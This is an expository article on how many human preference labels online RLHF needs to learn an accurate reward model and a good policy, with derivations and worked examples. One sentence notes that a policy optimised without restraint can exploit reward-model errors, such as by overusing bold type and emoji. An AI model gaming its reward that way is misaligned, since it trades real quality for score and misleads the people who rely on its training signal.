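# How many preference queries it takes to learn a reward model online

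## What is a reward model learned from, and what counts as a query?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today most often a language model, to produce outputs that people prefer. It uses comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score one consistently or to write down what makes an answer good. A developer collects many comparisons and fits a reward model to them, which is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The method grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made RLHF familiar as a way to train language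 models.

Human judgements are harder to collect than responses, because a computer can generate millions of responses but a person has to spend time on every comparison. If people make all the comparisons before training, working out how many are needed is a fairly ordinary statistical question. It gets harder when they make the comparisons during training, because the partly trained model generates the responses they compare.

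### One round of the loop

In this literature a language model is a policy: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good human-written answers. One round of online RLHF then runs as follows, in the form that both Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, and Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe:

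1. Draw a prompt x from a fixed distribution of prompts.
2. Sample two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the current policy.
3. Ask a person which of the two is better. The request is a preference query, and the answer is its label.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. Update the policy to favour responses that score well under the new reward model, and return to step 1.

Algorithms differ mostly in the second step. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Li and Yan's algorithm draws one from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy. Asking about the same pair again counts as a new query. For example, an algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* by Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) queries human evaluators about each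 chosen pair many times and averages the answers.

In offline RLHF, the reference policy generates all the responses, people label them once, and the developer fits one reward model and trains one policy against it. Li and Yan observed in 2025 that most implementations still worked this way. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a middle course that they call periodic RLHF. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, they gathered 25,600 comparisons with one policy, trained a new reward model and a new policy on all the comparisons gathered so far, and repeated the process.

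With a fixed dataset, the pairs are independent draws from one distribution, the case that textbook statistics handles best. But the labels cluster around whatever the reference policy tends to write, so as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike any that people compared. Online collection adds comparisons of the responses the policy now writes, but the pair in round t then depends on the labels of every earlier round, so the draws are neither independent nor from a single distribution. Mistakes can also perpetuate themselves. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a little unfavourable feedback, the policy may almost stop producing some kind of response. Few new comparisons then arrive to correct the estimate.

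### From labels to rewards

Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It posits a true reward r(x, y) for every response and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

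The function σ is the logistic function, so two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. With a reward gap of 1, the response with the higher reward is picked with probability 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, so about one person in four still picks the other. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Real people depart from this pattern in several ways, but it supplies a likelihood for the labels, which makes the refit in step 4 routine. From some class of candidate functions, the learner picks the one that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximising the sum of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all comparisons.

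Noise in the labels helps reveal the size of a reward gap. If everybody always chose the response with the higher reward, a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 10 would produce identical data. Wang and colleagues prove that such noise-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined, and that the same can happen when the learner does not know the function linking gaps to probabilities. Very large gaps cause a milder version of the problem. About one label in 150 goes against the better response at a gap of 5, and about one in 400 at a gap of 6. Telling these two gaps apart therefore takes hundreds of labels on a pair. This is one reason the reward range R_max, the largest difference in true reward between two responses to a prompt, repeatedly appears in the bounds.

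Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the difference between any two of those rewards, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Rewards of 3 and 2 therefore lead to the same 73% preference as rewards of 103 and 102. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt identify the reward function only up to a shift c(x) for each prompt x, however many labels there are. They cannot show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

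These shifts do no harm when choosing among responses to the same prompt, but they matter to anyone who wants to impose an absolute standard. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) explains that a requirement that average reward exceed some threshold has no meaning until somebody fixes the zero point, whereas the shifts don't affect a requirement to beat a baseline policy by some margin. To handle the ambiguity, Chen and colleagues subtract the average reward of a chosen comparison policy, and Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, allow a free offset for each prompt when they measure how far apart two reward functions are. "Error of the reward model" therefore means error in reward differences.

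### From rewards to a policy

Step 5 does not simply maximise the fitted reward. Human labels cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and a policy that chases the score without restraint can drift into behaviour that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues mention excessive bold type and emoji. The usual remedy is KL regularisation, a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref. The policy π maximises

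J(π) = average reward under π − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. The coefficient beta sets the strength of the penalty. Many papers use eta = 1/beta instead, so a large eta means a weak penalty.

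This objective has an exact solution, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(eta × r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula back into J. For a single prompt and any policy π, the objective becomes J(π) = beta × log Z(x) − beta × KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π_r. The same line gives the cost of using any other policy, which is exactly beta × KL(π ‖ π_r).

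Suppose the reference policy gives a good response a probability of 20% and a worse one 80%, and the good response's reward is higher by 1. The good response's probability rises to 40% with eta = 1 and to 97% with eta = 5. Adding a shift c(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the part of the reward that comparisons cannot identify does not affect the policy.

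An error of size e in the estimated reward gap between two responses changes their relative odds under the policy by a factor of exp(eta × e). Li and Yan cite beta values of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, so eta = 1/beta is between about 50 and 100. At eta = 50, an error of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about 150. A weaker penalty on the policy therefore requires a more accurate reward model.

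Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. Theorists mostly assume the learner has an oracle that returns π_r for any r, since they are concerned with labels, not computing time. Some algorithms don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula above for r and fits the policy directly to the labels, so the ratio of π to π_ref serves as an implicit reward model.

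### Three things that papers call samples

In the plain loop, T rounds use T prompts, 2T responses and T labels, so it hardly matters which of these "samples" refers to. In more elaborate algorithms, the counts can differ much more. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separately count prompts, feedback requests and the responses that the learner draws from the model. Their feedback is a numerical reward for each response, though they note that their main algorithms extend to comparisons. Their learner can skip feedback on a prompt, and it can generate many responses for each one it submits for feedback.

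In the experiments of Asghari and colleagues, the language model begins one step of the online algorithm by writing 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. The algorithm submits one pair of responses per prompt for labeling, which yields 64 labels (a large reward model stood in for the human raters). It then generates 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains the policy on the learned reward model's scores, with no new labels. The step uses 128 prompts and 2,048 responses but only 64 labels, so counting responses gives a figure 32 times as large as counting labels.

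Wang and colleagues use "sample complexity" for the number of interactions with the environment and "query complexity" for the number of calls to human evaluators. In their main result for rewards of this kind, the number of queries does not grow with the number of interactions. A bound on sample complexity therefore also limits the number of labels for an algorithm that asks once per round, but it can far exceed the number needed by an algorithm that asks selectively.

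### What the queries are supposed to achieve

A bound also depends on the goal, and authors pursue at least three.

One possible goal is an accurate reward model. The strong form of this goal is a margin of error for each pair's estimated reward difference that holds for all pairs of responses and all rounds at once. Zhang and colleagues prove such a guarantee for rewards that are linear in known features. A weaker form, which needs fewer queries, requires only that the squared error be small on average over the pairs that a particular policy produces. Errors can still be large on responses that the policy rarely gives.

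Another goal is to learn a good policy. Let π* be the optimal policy under the true reward and π̂ the policy that training returns. The goal is met when J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ epsilon. A developer who pays annotators and then ships a product would normally care about this goal. The reward model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, since errors on responses that both policies almost never produce have little effect on this difference.

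The third is small regret, where regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(π_t) over all T rounds. Regret matters when the people who answer the queries are also users who rely on the responses. This sum can understate the regret for those users, however. Wu and colleagues count only the current policy's regret, although half of the responses that people read come from the reference policy.

A regret bound can yield a bound on the final policy. If the learner picks one of its T policies at random, the expected shortfall is the regret divided by T. Regret that grows like √T therefore gives a shortfall of epsilon after roughly 1/epsilon² rounds, and regret that grows like log T gives the same shortfall after roughly 1/epsilon rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. A bound on the final policy does not yield a useful regret bound in the same way, because an algorithm may choose poor but informative responses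 for thousands of rounds and still finish with an excellent policy.

Because labels are random, no guarantee can be absolute. If five people who follow the Bradley–Terry model compare two responses with a reward gap of 1, the majority will choose the worse response about 12% of the time. Bounds therefore include two tolerances, epsilon and delta. Epsilon is the largest error the user accepts, measured in reward for the first goal and in J for the second. Delta is the accepted probability that misleading labels push the error above epsilon. The sample complexity is the number of observations that suffices to keep the error at or below epsilon with probability at least 1 − delta.

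### Realizability and notation

Nearly every bound also assumes realizability, which means that the true reward function is in the class of N candidates the learner searches. Real classes are infinite, but a standard technique replaces N with a covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a small distance of one of them. Realizability itself is harder to defend for neural networks. When it fails, part of the error comes from the class rather than from a shortage of data, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that this part may not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

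| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of labelled comparisons |
| T | number of rounds of the online loop |
| N | number of functions in the reward class |
| R_max | largest difference in true reward between two responses to a prompt |
| beta | weight of the KL penalty |
| eta | 1/beta |
| epsilon | accepted error |
| delta | accepted probability of exceeding that error |

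## How accurate is a reward model after n comparisons, and with what probability?

Take the offline case first, with n independent pairs from one fixed distribution of prompts and responses. For any pair, let p* be the true probability that a person prefers the first response, and p̂ the probability under the fitted reward model. The basic result is that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

mean of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ C × log(N/delta) / n.

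The mean is over new pairs from the same distribution, the logarithm is natural, and C is a constant. Doubling the number of labels halves the squared error, so halving the typical error takes four times as many labels.

### Deriving the basic bound

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind by first bounding the error on the n pairs in the dataset and then extending the bound to new pairs. Only the first step applies unchanged in the online setting.

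The learner picks the candidate that makes the labels most probable, so a wrong candidate can win only if it makes them at least as probable as the true function does. Take one candidate, which assigns probability p to some pair, and consider the square root of the ratio between its probability for the observed label and the true probability. Averaged over the randomness of the label, this root is

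√(p p*) + √((1 − p)(1 − p*)) ≤ 1 − (p − p*)²/2 ≤ exp(−(p − p*)²/2).

The labels are independent, so the product of the roots over all n pairs averages at most exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of (p − p*)² over those pairs. The candidate matches or beats the truth only if this product reaches 1. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m, so the candidate matches or beats the truth with probability at most exp(−S/2). A candidate that is wrong by 0.1 on each of 1,000 pairs has S = 10 and at most a 0.7% chance of matching or beating the truth. With 5,000 pairs, the chance is below one in 70 billion.

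That settles the matter for one candidate, but the learner searches N of them, and any one might get lucky. Here the union bound enters: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Every candidate with S above 2 log(N/delta) has at most a delta/N chance of beating the truth, so the chance that any of them does is at most delta. The winner therefore has S ≤ 2 log(N/delta), except with probability delta. (Wu and colleagues print this bound without the factor of 2, which their argument needs.)

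With a million candidates and delta = 0.05, each bad candidate can have at most a one in 20 million chance of winning. Meeting this requirement takes few extra labels because the chance falls exponentially as S grows. Halving delta adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log of 20 million, which is 16.8, so it takes about 4% more labels. Cutting delta from 0.05 to one in a million takes 64% more, and searching a trillion candidates instead of a million, with delta still at 0.05, takes 82% more.

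The second step relies on new pairs coming from the same distribution as the sampled ones. For any one candidate, a standard concentration inequality bounds the mean squared error over the whole distribution by twice the mean over the n sampled pairs, plus a term of order log(1/delta)/n. A second union bound extends this to all N candidates, giving a total bound of 6 log(2N/delta)/n. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same expression for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions using the square roots of their probabilities. It adds a term for cases where realizability fails.

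### From preference probabilities to rewards

A policy depends on rewards, so the error in probabilities has to become an error in reward gaps. The conversion depends on the slope of the logistic function, σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and falls towards zero as the gap grows in either direction. If the true and fitted gaps both lie between −R_max and R_max, an error of e in the gap changes the probability by at least σ′(R_max) × e. Hence

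squared error in reward gap ≤ squared error in probability / σ′(R_max)².

When R_max is large, the slope is close to exp(−R_max), so the required number of labels grows roughly as exp(2 R_max), or about sevenfold for each unit increase in R_max.

Suppose N = 1,000,000, delta = 0.05, C = 1, and the target mean squared error in the reward gap is 0.01. The middle column below gives log(N/delta) divided by 0.01 and by the squared slope. The last column uses the slope instead of its square.

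| R_max | Slope σ′(R_max) | Labels, dividing by the slope squared | Labels, dividing by the slope once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 43,000 | 8,600 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 150,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 820,000 | 37,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 38 million | 250,000 |

These figures show how the bound scales, not how many labels are needed in practice. With the constant of 6 derived above, the first entry in the middle column would be about 270,000. The target may also be too loose. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is enough to change the policy's odds by a factor of 150 at eta = 50. Keeping that factor below 2 would require an error of about 0.014 and about 50 times as many labels.

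The middle column, however, uses a worst-case conversion that treats every pair as if its gap were R_max, when most pairs may be much closer. If the true and fitted gaps stay below 1 on nearly all the pairs that matter, the row for R_max = 1 is the better guide, even if a few pairs differ by 5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward, because the function that turns probabilities back into rewards diverges as the probability approaches 0 or 1. For the simpler problem of scoring a fixed set of items, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives an error bound that doesn't require a bounded range but does require the comparisons together to carry enough information.

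The conversion also overstates the noise. A label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which equals the slope of the logistic function at that gap. Where the curve is flat, the labels are less sensitive to the reward but also less noisy. The squared error of an estimate is roughly the variance divided by the squared slope, so one factor of the slope cancels. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this cancellation for rewards that are linear in known features. The last column of the table shows how much this reduces the count, and at R_max = 5 the reduction is a factor of 150.

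The remaining factor is harder to avoid. A label on a pair with a gap of 5 carries about one thirty-eighth of the information of a label on an evenly matched pair, so such pairs take many labels to measure under any analysis. Wu and colleagues also divide by the slope only once, but they start from squared errors in probability, so they should divide by the slope squared. Because they restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, correcting this multiplies their bound by a constant of about five.

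### Linear rewards and the number of features

A million candidates is a small class, since three parameters with 100 possible settings each give that many combinations. With d such parameters, N = 100^d, so log N is proportional to d. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns learning rewards from demonstrations, makes this precise with a covering number. For a linear class, the logarithm of that number is at most d times a logarithmic factor, and the squared Hellinger distance shrinks at the rate d/n, again up to a logarithm.

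Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse linear rewards directly. They assume that r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, the features usually come from removing the model's last layer, so that only a new final layer has to learn from the labels. Let z_i be the difference between the feature lists of the two responses in comparison i. The data covariance is the matrix

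Σ = (1/n) × the sum of z_i z_iᵀ.

It records how much the comparisons vary in each direction of the feature space. Leaving out a small regularisation term, the bound for the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is that, with probability at least 1 − delta,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ) ≤ C × (d + log(1/delta)) / (γ² n).

The left side is the mean squared error in the reward gap over the n compared pairs. On the right, γ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap the assumptions allow. The bound has the same form as before, with d in place of log N.

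The proof bounds the estimate's error by comparing the gradient of the likelihood at the true weights with the likelihood's curvature. The gradient would be zero without noise. With noise, its squared size, measured relative to the data covariance, is of order (d + log(1/delta))/n. The curvature is at least γ times the data covariance in every direction. The error is at most proportional to the gradient's size divided by γ, so the bound on the squared error has γ² in the denominator.

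Higher confidence raises the bound by an even smaller percentage here than in the example with a million candidates, because the bound adds log(1/delta) to d, which is often far larger than the log N of 13.8 in that example. Li and colleagues use Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 features. With d at 4,096, cutting delta from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound by less than 0.3%.

A high dimension d greatly increases the estimated number of labels needed. If each of the 4,096 weights had 100 possible settings, log N would be about 18,900, and the 43,000 labels in the table would become 49 million. Yet Li and colleagues get useful predictions from reward models of this size trained on 30,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension, which may partly explain this result. In that case, d overstates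 how much the model has to learn.

When labellers rank more than two responses, n could mean the number of rankings or the number of pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at once, and its developers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but they are not independent because one person produces them all in a single judgement. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this practice in which n is the number of rankings. They also show that fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples than splitting it, and in their simulations this advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

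Real reward models are often neural networks in which every layer is trained, which makes the reward nonlinear in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to that case, but the extended bound includes a term that does not go to zero as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes that term by further assuming that the comparisons carry information about every parameter, that n exceeds some threshold, and that the range of allowed parameters is not too wide. Few developers could verify the first assumption for a network with billions of parameters.

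### Why a greedy policy can fail where data are thin

A small mean error on the compared pairs does not guarantee a good choice. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with four responses to one prompt and two features that matter. The first feature lowers the true reward by 1 and the second raises it by 0.1:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
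| B | yes | no | −1 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

The dataset compares A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. The comparisons of A and B determine the weight of the second feature, but only the comparison of B and C gives information about the first. With probability 27%, the person prefers B in that comparison. The fitted weight of the first feature is then positive, and a policy that picks the response with the highest fitted reward chooses A or B. It loses at least 1 in reward compared with D, and further comparisons of A and B don't help. The linear bound still holds, because an error of 2 on the one B–C pair adds only 4/n to the mean squared error.

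In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error on the compared pairs shrank, but the greedy policy did not improve. A pessimistic policy, which maximises the lowest reward under any weights consistent with the confidence bound, did improve. Its shortfall is at most of order √(d/n) times 1/γ times a coverage factor, which measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best responses. This factor stays near 1 in the example because the comparisons of A and B determine the weight on D's only feature.

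The greedy policy in this example has no KL penalty to keep it near a reference policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies the usual procedure of fitting a linear reward and then optimising it with the penalty. It proves upper and lower bounds on the shortfall that are of the same order, apart from a term caused by the penalty. The bounds contain the same slope constant and the rate √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that grows as the least-covered direction gets a smaller share of the data. If only one of the n comparisons covers that direction, as in the example, the factor grows like √n and cancels the benefit of more data.

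### What no method can beat

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If n is large enough relative to d, every method has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage factor Λ.

The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. Two of the responses, A and B, have the highest rewards and differ by a small margin, and which of them is better varies independently from prompt to prompt. On each prompt, A appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons, or about 6n/(dΛ²) labels. With m labels on a pair, no learner can reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√m. If the margin is of order Λ√(d/n), a learner therefore has to guess on a substantial share of the prompts, and each wrong guess lowers the reward by the full margin.

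The pessimistic policy achieves this rate, so its dependence on d, n and coverage is the best possible up to constants. The lower bound does not show that the dependence on γ is necessary, because the rewards in the construction stay within a small fixed range.

This result also describes the hardest problem for each n, whose margins shrink as the dataset grows. On a fixed problem, the margins don't change with n. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the shortfall can then fall like exp(−n/H), up to constants in the exponent, where H is large when the best responses lead by little or the dataset's comparisons measure that lead poorly. Their algorithm estimates the reward gap for each compared pair from how often each response won, then combines these estimates to get the gaps between other pairs, with weights that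 keep the variance low. It picks the right response unless the labels are misleading enough to push the errors above the leading margins, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with n. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound with an exponent of the same order.

They also show that if some difference between the features of two responses is not a linear combination of the feature differences in the dataset, two reward functions can fit the labels equally well and still disagree about the best response. No algorithm can then drive its shortfall to zero under both functions, even with unlimited labels on the same pairs.

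### When earlier answers choose the next pair

In online learning, the policy that generates the next pair depends on earlier labels, which can bias recorded win rates. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and the learner compares them once. If A loses, the learner never compares them again, so A's recorded win rate stays at 0%. If A wins, the learner compares them once more, and A's recorded win rate ends at either 50% or 100%, for an average of 75%. Each case happens half the time, so over many repetitions A's recorded win rate averages 37.5%, even though A has a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

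When earlier labels help choose later pairs, each label is still drawn from the usual distribution for its pair, but the choice of pairs now contains information about the labels. For example, if A and B are compared a second time only when A wins the first comparison, then a record with two comparisons shows that A won the first. Proofs for fixed data treat the pairs as given and the labels as independent of each other, which is no longer valid here.

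The likelihood argument can be repaired by processing the labels in order. Take the product of square roots from the first derivation and multiply each factor by exp((p − p*)²/2) for its pair. The running product starts at 1. However the learner chooses the next pair, the expected value of the product after the next label is at most its current value. A gambler who may use past results to decide how much to bet, but whose bets are never favourable, is in the same position. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and one that starts at 1 and stays positive has at most a delta/N chance of ever reaching N/delta. Applying the union bound to the N candidates gives, with probability at least 1 − delta and for every round t at once,

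sum of (p̂_t − p*)² over the pairs compared so far ≤ 2 log(N/delta),

where p̂_t comes from the fit after round t. This is the bound for fixed data with no surcharge for adaptivity.

*Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) states the underlying inequality for arbitrary sequences. *The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) derives a similar likelihood bound for sequential data and infinite classes, with a covering-type count in place of N. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) uses a bound for Bradley–Terry fits that holds in every round of a loop where one response comes from the changing policy and the other from the reference policy.

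For linear rewards, the standard tool is a self-normalised bound that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. It measures the accumulated noise relative to the accumulated information in each direction, and it holds for all rounds at once. According to *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* (2026), the squared radius of the confidence set is of order d for fixed data but grows to order d log(1 + t/(dλ)) for adaptively chosen data, where d is the number of features, t is the number of rounds and λ is a small regularisation constant. With 100 features, a million rounds and λ = 1, the logarithm is about 9. The paper cites a 2023 proof by Lattimore that no bound can avoid this increase for every adaptive way of choosing data, though extra structure in the choices can reduce it.

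Adaptivity increases error more when estimating a single quantity, such as one weight in the reward function. With fixed data, the error in one weight, relative to how much information the data contain about it, need not depend on the number of other weights. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (2023) discusses a lower bound showing that no estimator can keep this property when the data may be collected in any adaptive way.

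All these guarantees concern pairs that people have already compared. Offline, the step to new pairs was easy because they came from the same distribution. Online, the new fit produces a new policy, whose responses may have features that hardly appear in past comparisons. Suppose the two responses in each of the first 1,000 pairs differ only in length, and those in the next pair differ only in tone. The sum of squared errors so far may be tiny, but it doesn't limit the error for the next pair. In the linear case, the confidence set gives an error bar for every pair, but the bar for this one is as wide as the learner's prior assumptions allow. A guarantee on future pairs needs a further assumption that connects them to the past ones.

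### Learning from each label once

Refitting the reward model on every label after each round takes longer as labels accumulate. At round t, maximum-likelihood fitting needs on the order of log t passes over t labels, so one refit takes time proportional to t log t, and the learner has to store every past comparison. Over 100,000 rounds, the learner would process stored comparisons billions of times, even if each refit made only one pass.

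Li and colleagues replace the refit with a single update. Their learner stores the current weights and a matrix that accumulates the curvature of the likelihood from earlier comparisons. When a label arrives, the learner approximates the new comparison's likelihood term with a quadratic. It takes one step that balances this term against the accumulated curvature, moves the weights back into the allowed range if necessary, and discards the comparison. The time and storage per round depend on the number of features but do not grow with t.

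With probability at least 1 − delta, the method's confidence set contains the true weights in every round at once. Its radius is of order √d, up to logarithmic factors, in a norm that weights each past comparison by the slope of the logistic function near its estimated gap. Comparisons on the flat part of the curve therefore count for less. When Li and colleagues translate the result into the unweighted norm of earlier work, the squared error contains one factor of 1/slope instead of two. This saving comes from the weighting, not from discarding labels. A maximum-likelihood fit can have it too, if the analysis keeps the Hellinger distance instead of weakening it to squared errors in probability.

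Their experiments mainly support the claim about computation. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the learner selected 6,400 comparisons from an existing preference dataset. The one-pass method correctly predicted 70.4% of held-out preferences and trained in 1,489 seconds, compared with 69.8% and 4,982 seconds for maximum likelihood with the same selection strategy. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the one-pass method reached 67.1% in 1,325 seconds, and maximum likelihood reached 67.3% in 4,701 seconds. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the reported variation between runs, but the one-pass method cut training time by about 70% with both models. The implementation also departs from the theorem, because storing the full curvature matrix would be impractical for a large model. Li and colleagues instead approximate its effect using the current data and a damping term that increases during training.

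## What does a regression oracle supply?

Most of the bounds so far depend on the form of the reward model, such as a finite class or rewards linear in known features. Developers use neural networks and often change their design, so proofs tied to a particular design would keep going out of date. Theorists therefore treat the fitting step as a black box with a stated error, which they call a regression oracle. They prove that a rule for choosing responses has small regret whenever the oracle's error is small. The proof covers any model class, including neural networks, but someone still has to justify the stated error for the model in use.

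*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) calls this division of labour Estimation-to-Decisions. One of the best-known algorithms based on it is SquareCB, which is designed for contextual bandit problems. In each round of such a problem, the learner sees a context, picks one of K actions and observes a numerical reward for that action only. SquareCB is part of the machine-learning software Vowpal Wabbit, and companies including Uber and Expedia have used the algorithm or its sampling rule.

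The main alternative is to keep a confidence set, which contains every reward function that fits the past labels almost as well as the best one. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) proposes an algorithm of this kind for preference labels. For each possible pair, the algorithm adds the two estimated rewards to the largest disagreement within the confidence set about the difference between them, and it queries the pair with the highest total. With a neural network, finding that disagreement would mean searching through all the networks that fit almost equally well, whereas a rule based on an oracle needs only the predictions of one fitted model.

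### Preference labels as regression data

Regression estimates the average outcome for each input. Here the input z is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the label, which is 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The average label for z is the preference probability p*(z), so a procedure that minimises squared error on the labels estimates p*(z) without observing any probabilities. For example, if p*(z) is 0.73, predicting 0.73 gives an expected squared error of 0.197, and a prediction that is off by e increases that error by e².

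The functions in the class can be derived from reward functions using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which case N reward functions give at most N functions to choose from. The class can also consist of functions that assign a probability to each pair directly, without using rewards, which allows cycles where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) point out in *Beyond UCB* that replacing the oracle's squared error with another strongly convex loss, such as the log loss used in ordinary reward-model training, gives the same kind of guarantee under realizability.

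The oracle's stated error is measured in probabilities, so where the logistic curve is flat, it can be small even when the estimated rewards are far off. An oracle that estimates a reward gap of 8 when the true gap is 5 could repeat the mistake in almost 25,000 rounds before its squared probability errors added up to 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this effect saturation and choose pairs in a way that limits the harm.

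### Offline and online oracles

An offline regression oracle takes n independent examples from one distribution and returns one function p̂. With probability at least 1 − delta,

mean of (p̂(z) − p*(z))² ≤ E_off(n, delta),

where the mean is over new inputs from the same distribution. For a class of N functions, E_off is of order log(N/delta)/n, as Qin and Zhang (2026) note in *Taming the Monster Every Context*. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, by the argument of the previous section.

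An online regression oracle handles a sequence. In round t it outputs a function p̂_t, then receives the input z_t, and only afterwards gets the label. The choice of z_t may depend on everything that has happened so far, including p̂_t itself. With probability at least 1 − delta,

sum of (p̂_t(z_t) − p*(z_t))² over rounds 1 to T ≤ E_on(T, delta).

Foster and Rakhlin introduced this oracle in a slightly different form. They require that, on every possible sequence, the oracle's total squared error in predicting the labels exceed that of the best function in the class by at most a stated amount. Under realizability, this implies the bound above with high probability. For a finite class, E_on is of order log(N/delta).

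Dividing E_on by T gives log(N/delta)/T, the same rate as for the offline oracle. With a finite class, the online guarantee therefore requires no more labels than the offline one, apart from constants. It is also much stronger, because it covers the next input even if that input is unlike any earlier one, whereas the offline bound covers only inputs like those in the training data.

The classical way to achieve this is exponential weights, which averages over all N functions instead of picking the one that fits best. Every function starts with weight 1/N. After each label, the learner multiplies each function's weight by the probability that function assigned to the label, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The next prediction is the weighted average. The probability these predictions assign to the whole label sequence equals the average of the N functions' probabilities for it, which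 is at least 1/N times the probability under the true function. The learner's total log loss is therefore at most log N above that of the true function. In each round, the expected excess is the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions, which is at least 2(p̂_t − p*)². The expected sum of squared errors is therefore at most (log N)/2, however long the sequence is and whoever chooses the inputs. For a million functions, this bound is 6.9.

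The difficulty is computation, because the learner has to store a weight for every function. A reward model with 4,096 parameters and 100 possible settings for each would need 10^8192 weights. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) calls the online oracle a much stronger assumption than an offline one because optimal and efficient online methods exist only for particular function classes, far fewer than for offline regression.

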